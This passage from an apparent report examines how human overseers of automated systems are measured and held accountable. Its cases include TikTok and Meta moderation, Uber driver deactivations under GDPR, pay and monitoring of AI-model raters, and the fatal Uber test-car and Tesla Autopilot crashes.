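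Gebrekidan reports that a lower accuracy score meant a lower salary, and that pay rises depended on reviews tied to metrics that kept changing. One former moderator, Julius, said that a colleague who did "just 0.2% better" might get a bonus when you didn't. He also described the performance improvement plan and its rule of three scores below 90 per cent. Workers often contested the decisions that had put them on the plan, and Julius found the back and forth stressful.

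Requiring three low scores in a row protects moderators from bad luck. Suppose a moderator agrees with the reference labels 92 per cent of the time, and each score is based on 50 decisions. The chance of scoring below 90 per cent is about one in five for a single score, but less than one in a hundred for three in a row. The rule doesn't protect moderators when the labels are consistently wrong about the same kind of video, because they will lose the same points every time.

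Gebrekidan's study, published by the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project on people who moderate and label data, is the best account of a three-layer arrangement in moderation. But it has only eleven interviewees, all under pseudonyms, and the rule about three low scores comes from Julius alone. The targets may have changed since the layoffs of August 2025. Gebrekidan also doesn't say whether the quality analysts could see the AI system's verdict, which affects how much to trust their labels.

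### How approving everything can win

In a hypothetical example, an AI system makes 1,000 moderation decisions and gets 50 wrong. The reference label is correct for the 950 decisions the AI got right and for 20 of the 50 it got wrong, but it repeats the AI's mistake in the other 30.

One reviewer approves everything. A second reviewer catches 40 of the 50 mistakes, spread evenly over both groups, and never overrides a correct decision. The table shows how many of each reviewer's answers match the reference label.

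| | Approves everything | Catches 40 of 50 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (950 cases) | 950 | 950 |
| AI wrong, label right (20) | 0 | 16 |
| AI wrong, label repeats the mistake (30) | 30 | 6 |
| Score | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| Real accuracy | 95.0% | 99.0% |

The reviewer who did nothing scores 0.8 percentage points higher than the careful reviewer, four times the margin that Julius said could decide a bonus. A manager who looked only at the careful reviewer's 40 overrides would see 24 marked as errors and might conclude that the reviewer overrides too readily.

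The ranking depends on how often the label repeats the AI's mistake. Each time the careful reviewer catches a mistake, they gain a match if the label is right and lose one if it isn't. Both reviewers score 97.5 per cent when the label repeats exactly half of the mistakes, and the careful reviewer scores higher when the label repeats fewer. If it repeats 10 of the 50, the careful reviewer scores 98.4 per cent and the other scores 96.0. The point at which they tie stays at half however many mistakes the careful reviewer catches, provided they catch the same share of the mistakes the label repeats as of those it doesn't, and raise no false alarms. Each false alarm loses them another match, which makes it harder for them to score higher than the other reviewer.

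Nobody knows how often human labels repeat an AI's mistakes in a typical moderation audit, but the Reddit figures suggest they could plausibly repeat half of them. In the contested sample, the auditing model judged 12.7 per cent of the first model's decisions indefensible, and the human label agreed with the first model in a little under half of those cases. In a random sample of ordinary Reddit traffic, it judged 7.7 per cent indefensible, and the human label agreed with the first model in roughly three-quarters. A decision that lacks support in the written rules isn't always a mistake, so these shares are only a rough guide.

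With perfect labels, the two reviewers would rank in the right order, at 99.0 and 95.0 per cent, but both would still meet a 90 per cent target. A reviewer can meet that target without reading any posts, as long as the AI system is right more than 90 per cent of the time.

The posts that reach people are often the hard ones, though, and the AI may do much worse on them. Suppose it gets 200 of 1,000 wrong. A reviewer who approves everything now scores 80 per cent against perfect labels and fails. But if the labels again repeat three-fifths of the AI's mistakes, that reviewer scores 92 per cent and passes. A reviewer who catches 160 of the 200 mistakes scores 88.8 per cent, and in London would have faced a performance plan after three scores that low.

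Even with these flawed labels, an employer could measure reviewers better by separately reporting how many of the AI's mistakes each one caught. In the original example, the labels identify 20 of the AI's mistakes. The careful reviewer caught 16 of these and the other caught none, so the figure would show the employer which of them was checking. The same arithmetic applies to people who rate AI models for a living, who can face similar agreement scores.

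### Meta's move to language models

Meta is now giving much of this work to LLMs. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors for content enforcement, and would introduce more advanced AI systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It said people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

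*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June. The headline applies the 90 per cent to staff, but The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, describes it as the share of human review requests that Meta wants LLMs to handle for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta also cut 8,000 jobs in May, including some on its integrity teams, which work on problems such as disinformation and incitement, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

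Meta says its newer systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 per cent more real violations. The lower error rate is believable, given that Pinterest's LLMs had already matched a non-expert reviewer. Some of Meta's early results were much stronger. In tests on adult sexual solicitation, its AI caught twice as much violating content as the review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes.

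What the 13 per cent means for accountability depends on how Meta decided which answers were right. If policy experts labelled the test cases without seeing the reviewers' or the AI's answers, the comparison is fair. If the labels came from ordinary reviewers, the comparison may favour the AI, which learned from such reviewers' past decisions. The human reviewers' working conditions also matter. The company chose the time limit, and an AI system that beats people who have 21 seconds per video might not beat the same people if they had two minutes.

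An average can also hide large differences. Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the AI systems have trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often take down posts that should stay up. One employee called the change "really a mess", according to Harrison Dupré's summary of the Guardian's report. Staff who deal with complaints see more failures than successes, and many have reason to fear for their jobs. But their account is compatible with the 13 per cent figure, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall while making more in a particular language, such as Amharic. Meta's statement that its AI works in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online doesn't show how well it works in each.

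### When the team has gone

One Meta employee told the Guardian they had tried several times to reach certain teams about an issue, only to find that the teams no longer existed. A log may still show what a disbanded team decided, but accountability requires someone who can explain why, and nobody is left to do that.

Outsourcing causes a similar problem more slowly. TikTok had cut more than 400 jobs in London by November 2025, according to Gebrekidan, and the wider plan was to replace staff there with contractors in Portugal. Julius said contractors already did almost all of the moderation. When a contract ends, the outsourcing firm may keep the workers' scores while the platform keeps the decisions and whatever it has trained on them, so neither has the whole record.

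A moderator might wrongly approve a video in 21 seconds and lose their job a few months later, while the decision remains one of millions in a model's training data. If the model approves a similar video the next year, the moderator has contributed to the error in a small way, but can't correct the label and may not know that the company still uses it. The people who can be held responsible are those who chose to train on hurried decisions, tested the model and put it into use. Meta said in its March announcement that experts will "design, train, oversee, and evaluate" its AI systems. If so, those experts and the managers who approve each launch should answer for ordinary errors, as a contractor's moderator once would have.

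Cutting reviewers therefore doesn't have to leave a responsibility gap. The person who was easiest to blame is gone, but a smaller group with much more control remains. This group can see error rates across many cases and hold back a model that does badly in one language. But outsiders must be able to find out who these people are and what they knew. One insider told the Financial Times that there isn't enough oversight for such a fast rollout.

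Some outside scrutiny has begun. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has had early access to the new system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, published in October 2026, the Board welcomed the possible benefits, including that human reviewers would see less disturbing material. It also repeated its call for independent oversight and for the data needed to assess performance accurately. The Board's access is confidential, so it can ask Meta questions that a user can't. Someone whose post the AI wrongly removes can appeal, but they can't learn from Meta's published averages how often the system makes that mistake in their language, or who decided that the rate was acceptable.

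## Automated removal and pay: gig platforms and the rating of AI models

Warehouse workers and moderators usually get a warning or a performance plan before they lose their jobs, but a gig platform can close a worker's account and cut off the income from it at once. Uber drivers have challenged such closures in court, and their cases show in some detail what happens between a software alert and a closed account. The drivers do not oversee AI, so their experience shows only the upper layer, in which software monitors people. But the Uber employees who checked the software's fraud alerts did oversee an automated system. So do the people who grade AI models' answers, many of whom find the work through gig platforms and can lose it just as suddenly.

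### From an alert to a closed account

According to *FareShare* (2025), a paper about a tool that helps American drivers contest such decisions, Uber and Lyft commonly close accounts because a passenger complains about safety, a background check turns up a problem, or the company doubts that the account is genuine. Some alerts come from the companies' own software and some from outside firms such as Checkr, which runs background checks. Drivers may find out from a pop-up in the app, a text message or an email. According to the paper, the companies also lack clear thresholds for the violations that lead to removal.

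Uber's Real-Time ID Check requires drivers to take a selfie, and software compares it with the photo on the account. A mismatch may mean that the driver has lent the account to someone else, but poor lighting can also cause one.

Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that it handled suspected fraud in two stages, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Software called ERAF first applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to examine facts beyond the software's information before they confirmed the fraud or ruled it out.

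That instruction matters a great deal if fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 drivers are cheating, and the software catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest drivers. It will produce 900 correct alerts and 990 false ones. A reviewer who confirmed every alert would remove more honest drivers than dishonest ones, even though the software classifies almost 99 per cent of drivers correctly. To tell the two groups apart, the reviewer needs information the software did not use, and the driver is an obvious source.

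### Why the court doubted the human review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect them. Four drivers argued that Uber had violated this right. Uber replied that its employees made the decisions, and says a lower court accepted this. On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument for three of the four drivers.

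Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the decisions came from an office in Krakow, and that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the staff there had. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which staff had spoken to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the removal permanent. Uber had therefore failed to show that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

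The remaining driver lost. Uber had told the driver which behaviour led to the removal and had interviewed them beforehand, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough. But an interview shows only that a person took part, not that the interviewer was free to disagree with the software or that the accusation was true.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary (Metikoš, 2023), summarises a stricter test from European data protection authorities' guidance, under which the person who intervenes must have both the authority and the competence to change the decision. These requirements overlap with the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues expect of an overseer. The Krakow team may have met both requirements, but Uber didn't prove it. The share of alerts that the team overturned would have been useful evidence, because a team that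 never overturns one is either working with near-perfect software or adding very little.

The published accounts of the case don't mention any speed or accuracy targets for the risk team. They show people overseeing software that monitors other workers, but no software monitoring the overseers. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review", and stressed that the rulings concerned only a few drivers it had removed between 2018 and 2020.

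### Pay and the right to an explanation

The court decided two related cases on the same day, about what Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, had to tell drivers about their software. TaxiPoint reports that Ola had to disclose meaningful information about the earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" it used to allocate work. Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data to set pay and distribute rides. The court treated Uber's dynamic pricing as a series of decisions that together affected drivers considerably, even though a single fare has little effect on anyone's income. Software that sets a rater's pay task by task could be viewed the same way.

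According to Metikoš, the companies had to disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets, and Uber added that explaining its anti-fraud methods would help people evade them. The concern about evasion is reasonable, since a driver who knows the exact threshold can stay just below it. The court replied that this concern could not justify withholding everything, because a company can explain which factors counted without publishing each rule.

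Metikoš makes a different criticism, that the court limited this right to fully automated decisions, whereas the Austrian data protection authority had applied it more widely in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a genuine human decision at the end may no longer have to explain the software that prompted it. The driver whom Uber interviewed also lost the claim for information. Human review can therefore give a driver one protection and remove another, even when the driver is reviewed only because the software flagged them.

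By October 2023, Uber had still not given two drivers the information the appeal court had ordered, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. Uber had supplied more detail about the human review, but nothing meaningful about the software's logic or the factors it used. A district court ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information about its business model.

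### Suspensions that nobody reviewed

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, in a case that began with complaints from more than 170 French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that Uber's software had deactivated accounts without any human involvement. It did so temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and sometimes permanently over low customer ratings.

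The violations took place from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed, so the fine isn't final. A spokesperson told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate and that the company's policies include human review (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

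Even a temporary suspension stops a driver's income from Uber. A reviewer can later restore the account, but by then the driver has already lost the fares. If people review only permanent removals, the software can still suspend drivers without human review.

### Grading models for a living

AI laboratories pay people to judge their models' answers. A rater may choose the better of two answers to the same question, or score a single answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The laboratory uses some of these judgements to train its models and others to test them. Mercor supplies workers for both purposes, according to Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors. Mercor has access to more than 30,000 specialists in fields such as medicine, law and banking, and uses AI to vet applicants.

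Unlike a moderator, who can take down a post, a rater usually has no power over what the public is reading at that moment. Thousands of ratings together affect what later models do, but any single rater has very little influence and may never learn what became of a judgement. Data work also includes jobs that involve no oversight, such as labelling photographs before there is a model to check.

Pay for this work varies widely. Josh Dzieza of The Verge spoke to dozens of people who produce training data for companies such as Mercor. One screenwriter called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme", and an extract in Longreads mentions a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Dzieza writes that to earn well, workers need speed, luck and the right expertise, and must satisfy each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

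A platform has some reason to keep its metrics secret, because raters who know exactly how it scores them can aim for the score. But secrecy also prevents honest raters from noticing that a metric penalises careful work. A rater who spends ten minutes checking a legal citation can't argue that this time should count if they don't know how the platform counts it.

### How platforms watch the raters

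In a February 2026 report with the German development agency GIZ, the Indian research organisation Aapti Institute described how companies monitor data workers and content moderators. The report draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three meetings with workers, organisers and others, focused on Africa and Asia. Companies may track workers through their webcams and record their mouse movements, keystrokes and the websites they visit. They measure workers' speed, accuracy and output. Workers with bad scores can lose a bonus, receive a warning or be removed, and some companies apply performance penalties to a whole team.

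One expert described a 50-second limit per task. A participant in another discussion said workers were not allowed a single mistake. These are individual reports from a varied industry, so they don't establish what a typical rater faces. The Aapti Institute also stresses that people still run much of this system. At one firm, a worker under strain could ask a supervisor for a lighter workload. Workers without such a supervisor may have nobody to ask, and some lose their accounts without a clear reason or any way to appeal.

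In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), a worker called Grace describes being tracked by both Meta and Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. She checked in with a biometric scan and turned on Zoho, which Sama used to monitor attendance. Meta's own system also recorded everything from bathroom breaks to daily productivity. Grace earned about $230 a month before tax for training Meta's AI, including the AI in its Ray-Ban glasses. Her work may have consisted of labelling footage rather than judging a model's output, so the case clearly shows that she was monitored, but not that she oversaw AI.

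In April 2026 Sama announced that it was making Grace and more than 1,000 colleagues redundant, after Meta gave notice that it was ending its work with Sama in Nairobi. Grace said managers blamed a Swedish newspaper report in February about intimate footage captured by the glasses. Meta had emptied the work queues on the night of that report. Workers' individual scores did not protect them, because Meta could end everyone's work without finding fault with any particular worker.

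Meta said that Sama was the employer, while Sama pointed to its compliance with Kenyan law. Neither replied to Arends's request for comment. This division of responsibility seems too convenient, given how closely Meta was involved in the work. "Everything was on their software," Grace said of Meta, except for time tracking, which was on Sama's side. A client that records workers' bathroom breaks has some control over their conditions, even if another company employs them.

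### Fraud and borrowed answers

Companies have good reasons to check who is working. A laboratory that pays for a doctor's opinion of a medical answer needs to know that a doctor gave it. The Aapti Institute reports that some companies use live video to verify workers' identity, and that some try to catch people who disguise their location with virtual private networks to reach better opportunities. It also describes an online worker who kept working after several removals by using relatives' accounts.

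The laboratory wants human judgement that is independent of its models. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and pastes in the reply submits the chatbot's preference as their own, and the laboratory may then train a new model to share it. Schroeder and colleagues found that even honest annotators moved towards an AI's suggestions when shown its labels, so a laboratory has reason to worry about raters who consult one secretly.

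Activity tracking can help detect this. If a 300-word explanation appears after a single keyboard shortcut, the rater may have copied it from a chatbot, or simply drafted it in another program. A quick series of choices with no mouse movement between them might come from an automated script. Detection is much harder when the rater only has to choose between two answers, because a click contains no writing to analyse. A rater could ask a chatbot on their phone and leave almost no trace.

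False accusations add up over many tasks. Suppose a detector wrongly flags an honest rater on 1 task in 100, and each error is independent. Over 200 tasks, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A platform that removed people after the first flag would lose most of its honest raters within those 200 tasks. It could wait for a pattern of flags, but an honest rater who always drafts elsewhere would produce a pattern too. The platform needs a reviewer who can ask for an explanation, a safeguard the Amsterdam court found missing for the three Uber drivers.

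Heavy monitoring may also encourage some of the conduct it is supposed to prevent. A rater who has less than a minute for each task and could lose the work over one mistake has a strong reason to ask a chatbot for help.

### From a rushed choice to a trained model

A rater might have 50 seconds to compare two answers on whether it is safe to take two painkillers together. The shorter answer is correct, while the longer one sounds more thorough but is wrong. At 240 words a minute, the rater could read only 200 words in that time, and two answers totalling 600 words would take two and a half minutes. The rater might therefore skim both and choose the longer one.

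Pay can make workers rush in the same way, even without a timer. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, pays independent contractors by the task, according to Arends. At a flat rate per task, someone who takes 150 seconds over each comparison earns a third as much per hour as someone who takes 50.

The laboratory collects many such choices and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. A common formula gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

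P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to the two answers. The further apart they are, the higher the predicted probability that people will choose the higher-scoring answer. If a share p of raters prefers A, the gap r_A − r_B that best fits their choices is ln(p / (1 − p)).

This example covers only questions where the longer answer is wrong, and assumes that careful raters choose correctly 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how the gap changes when half of the raters rush. A positive gap means the reward model scores the correct answer higher.

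| How the raters choose | Share choosing the correct answer | Gap in favour of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads both answers | 90% | +2.20 |
| Half read, half guess at random | 70% | +0.85 |
| Half read, half pick the longer answer | 45% | −0.20 |

Random guesses weaken the signal but don't bias it, and the laboratory can partly compensate by collecting more ratings. A shortcut that raters share does much more harm, because the reward model learns to favour the wrong answer and more ratings of the same kind reinforce the error. The laboratory then trains its language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, and a user who asks about painkillers may get a long, confident and dangerous reply.

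Real reward models learn from many kinds of questions at once, so these gaps show the direction of the effect but not its likely size. Laboratories also use feedback from other AI models and tasks whose results software can check, such as writing a program that runs. Human ratings matter most where software can't check the result, as with advice or tone.

Scoring raters against the majority can mislead a platform, as it can with moderators. In the last row of the table, the platform would mark the rushed raters right every time on these questions, and the careful ones right only 10 per cent of the time. If it then removed the lowest scorers, it would lose the people who were reading the answers, and the next batch of ratings would be worse.

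Testing can also repeat the mistake. If similar raters compare the new model with the old one under the same time limit, they may prefer the new model because its answers are longer. The laboratory would need a golden set like Pinterest's, large enough to show that raters were choosing longer answers when they shouldn't.

### The records that would lead back to the rater

Suppose the user's bad advice comes to light a year later. To find out whether rushed ratings contributed, an investigator would need most of these records:

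| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Both answers and the version of the model that wrote them | What was the rater comparing? |
| The instructions in force that day | Did the rater follow them? |
| Time spent, the time limit and the pay per task | Could the rater have read both answers? |
| The reference label and how the platform chose it | Did the platform reward the wrong choice? |
| All raters' choices, including any that the platform discarded | Did one person make the mistake, or most of them? |
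| The ratings in each training and test set | Did the laboratory use this rating, and for what? |
| The reward model and training run behind each released model | Which models learned from it? |

The investigator would start with the released model and work backwards to the reward model and its training data. They could look for comparisons about medicines in which the longer answer won, and check how long the raters took. The laboratory could then retrain the reward model without the hurried ratings. If the new version scored the correct answer higher, those ratings probably mattered. This test works for batches, but removing a single rating from many thousands will almost never change the result measurably. It would be wrong to hold one rater responsible for the bad advice just because their rating appears in the data.

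As in outsourced moderation, different companies may hold different records. Grace's account suggests that Meta had both the work and a measure of productivity, so it could probably have compared them, but Sama could not. In other supply chains, the platform may have a record of how long a rater took, while only the laboratory knows which ratings it used. Arends cites research by SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit, that found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. It may be impossible to match the records later unless the contract requires both sides to keep the same code for each rating.

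Keeping all this puts raters at risk, since a detailed history of their working speed could be used against them long after a project ends. But the investigator doesn't need most of the monitoring data. They have to know that the rater had 50 seconds for two long answers, and they can know that without webcam footage, a list of websites or the rater's name. A code can replace the name, as long as the platform can still reach the rater to ask about the reasons for their choice.

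## Measuring attention: people who supervise automated vehicles

Moderators and raters leave a record with every decision, but a person can supervise an automated vehicle well for an hour without doing anything visible. Driver-monitoring systems therefore estimate the person's attention. A test car fitted with one is the clearest example of all three layers. The driving system controls the car, an operator watches the road and the driving system, and a monitoring system measures whether the operator is watching.

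### How a car estimates attention

Most driver-monitoring systems use a camera, a steering-wheel sensor or both. The camera faces the driver, often with an infrared light so that it works at night, and software uses the position of the head and eyes to estimate where the driver is looking. The wheel sensor measures the small forces from the driver's hands. It is a much less informative measure of attention, because a person can hold the wheel while reading a phone.

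The software then needs a rule for how much looking away is too much. In the simplest design, a timer starts when the driver's gaze leaves the road and resets when it returns. This timer misses a driver who repeatedly looks away for two seconds at a time, so a better design also adds up the time spent looking away over the last half-minute or so.

Once the driver passes the limit, the warnings escalate. The car might show a message, then sound a chime or vibrate the seat, and then slow down. The last step is lockout, which prevents the driver from using the automation for the rest of the trip or longer. An employer can also send the recording to a supervisor, who may coach or dismiss the operator.

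Gaze is only a rough guide to attention. On camera, a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else looks attentive, and one who checks a screen because their employer requires it may look distracted.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat. Uber required its operators to watch the road and the driving system, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data and cabin video to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its November 2019 report.

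| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
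| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control when Vasquez steers | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The driving system had tracked her for 5.6 seconds without ever classifying her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet the company used motorised dummies to train its operators for that situation, and so relied on them to handle a hazard it had left out of the software.

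Even when the system recognised the emergency, it did not brake hard. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so it had the system wait one second whenever avoiding a collision required unusually hard braking. During that second the system would check the hazard again, or the operator would take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began. After that, the system would brake as hard as Uber allowed if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe.

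Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The car's standard system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

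Although the car alerted Vasquez late, she could have seen the danger by looking up. Street lights lit the road and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and the brake and steering wheel worked. Vasquez therefore had more opportunity to act than a moderator who has no time to check a policy.

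Vasquez's self-control is harder to judge. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it rarely fails. A more reliable system can make this worse, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the driving system on. But records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, which is different from losing concentration after staring at an empty road. Complacency may explain why she thought she could look away, but it only partly excuses her.

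### One operator and a camera nobody checked

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both tasks to one operator. Uber said this let it increase the number of test vehicles. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague beside them who might object if they used a phone.

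Each car had a camera facing the operator. Uber managers told the NTSB that they checked videos at random, but the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. With so few checks, other operators probably broke the ban without being caught. Uber therefore had good reason to know that phones were a problem when it was removing the second person from the car.

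Investigators found no sign that Uber had looked at any of Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had never received a reprimand, and she had earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Uber based the reward on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which it could apparently assess without checking whether operators watched the road.

The video from the night of the crash shows how much inattention a check could have found. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and Vasquez spent nearly 11 of them (34 per cent) looking down at the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In about the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

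A system that chimed whenever Vasquez looked down for three seconds would have gone off about seven times in those three minutes. The final chime might still have come too late. Vasquez last looked down six seconds before impact, so it would have sounded three seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an operator had to brake about two seconds before impact to be sure of stopping, which would have left Vasquez about one second to look up, understand the situation and brake. The earlier chimes would probably have mattered more, particularly if they had led a supervisor to intervene.

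At the time of the crash, Uber recorded its operators but had no software measuring their attention. It added this software when it resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, which gave its test cars all three layers for the first time. The cars were limited to 25 mph and again carried two people. A camera system from Nauto sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. It also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video and decided whether to act. Uber called the system a coaching tool.

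### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing.

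This puts the person nearest the crash first, much as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict. But Elish's term describes people who had little control, and Vasquez had a good deal. The six recommendations have a different emphasis from the probable cause. They are addressed to federal and state authorities, an association of vehicle administrators and Uber, and none is about operators trying harder.

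In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also accused Uber of automation complacency. He believed the company had decided it didn't need the second person because the tests were going so well. Managers who see months of good results can become as complacent as the operator in the car, and their decisions affect the whole fleet.

An Arizona executive order issued in March 2018, shortly before the crash, required a written safety statement from companies testing empty vehicles but not from those with an operator on board. The state therefore relied on the operator's presence without asking whether the company had any plan to keep that person attentive.

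### What happened to Vasquez and Uber

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of March 2019, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but did not explain why. Polk wrote that the video of the collision probably misrepresents the scene, and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see. Polk then returned the case so that the original office could consider other charges. The letter came eight months before the NTSB published its criticisms of Uber.

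Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal website). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated felony", which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

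Her lawyers said she had been looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that point. She pleaded guilty, so no jury decided which account was true. If she was reading work messages, Uber would bear more of the blame, although she would still have been looking away from the road.

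The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Vasquez also had to take notes, which a colleague had previously done. But she was not entering notes before the crash, so the extra task does not explain why she looked down. The defence's stronger argument was that a crash was a matter of time with only one person in the car.

The cabin camera did not stop Vasquez from looking down, but it gave investigators a detailed record of each time she did. Operators could reasonably object to a camera whose footage managers review only after someone dies. But the NTSB criticised Uber for monitoring its operators too little, and recommended that regulators check companies' plans for keeping operators attentive.

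These criticisms are compatible, because the value of monitoring depends on whether anyone acts on it. Uber had 16 supervisors for 254 operators in Tempe. They could not have watched every hour of video, but they could have reviewed short clips selected by software. A system that sends clips to supervisors also records how they respond. If Vasquez's supervisor had received dozens of reports and ignored them, investigators would have had evidence against Uber as precise as the evidence against Vasquez.

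### How a jury divided the blame

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury had to weigh the driver's fault against the company's. Nobody had to do this in the Arizona case, because the operator pleaded guilty and the company settled. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo in April 2019, with its Autopilot driver assistance on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

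McGee was a customer, so no employer was measuring his work, but he too was supposed to supervise an automated system while the car monitored him. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers by sensing force on the steering wheel and did not track their eyes.

Tesla argued that it should not be held responsible for a distracted driver, but in August 2025 the jury found it 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury decided the way Tesla had designed and introduced Autopilot helped enable McGee's inattention.

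Tesla had some warning of the risk. *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019), testimony to the US Senate by the then chair of the NTSB, describes what the agency had found in earlier Autopilot crashes. Tesla told drivers that the system was for roads without cross traffic, but the software let them use it elsewhere. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to suitable roads and get better at sensing whether drivers were engaged. Tesla replied to the first recommendation that the driver decides where the system is acceptable to use. That answer relies heavily on the driver's judgment, and Sumwalt told the senators that drivers are poor at monitoring automation.

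The 33 per cent split applied only to the compensation, which totalled roughly $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

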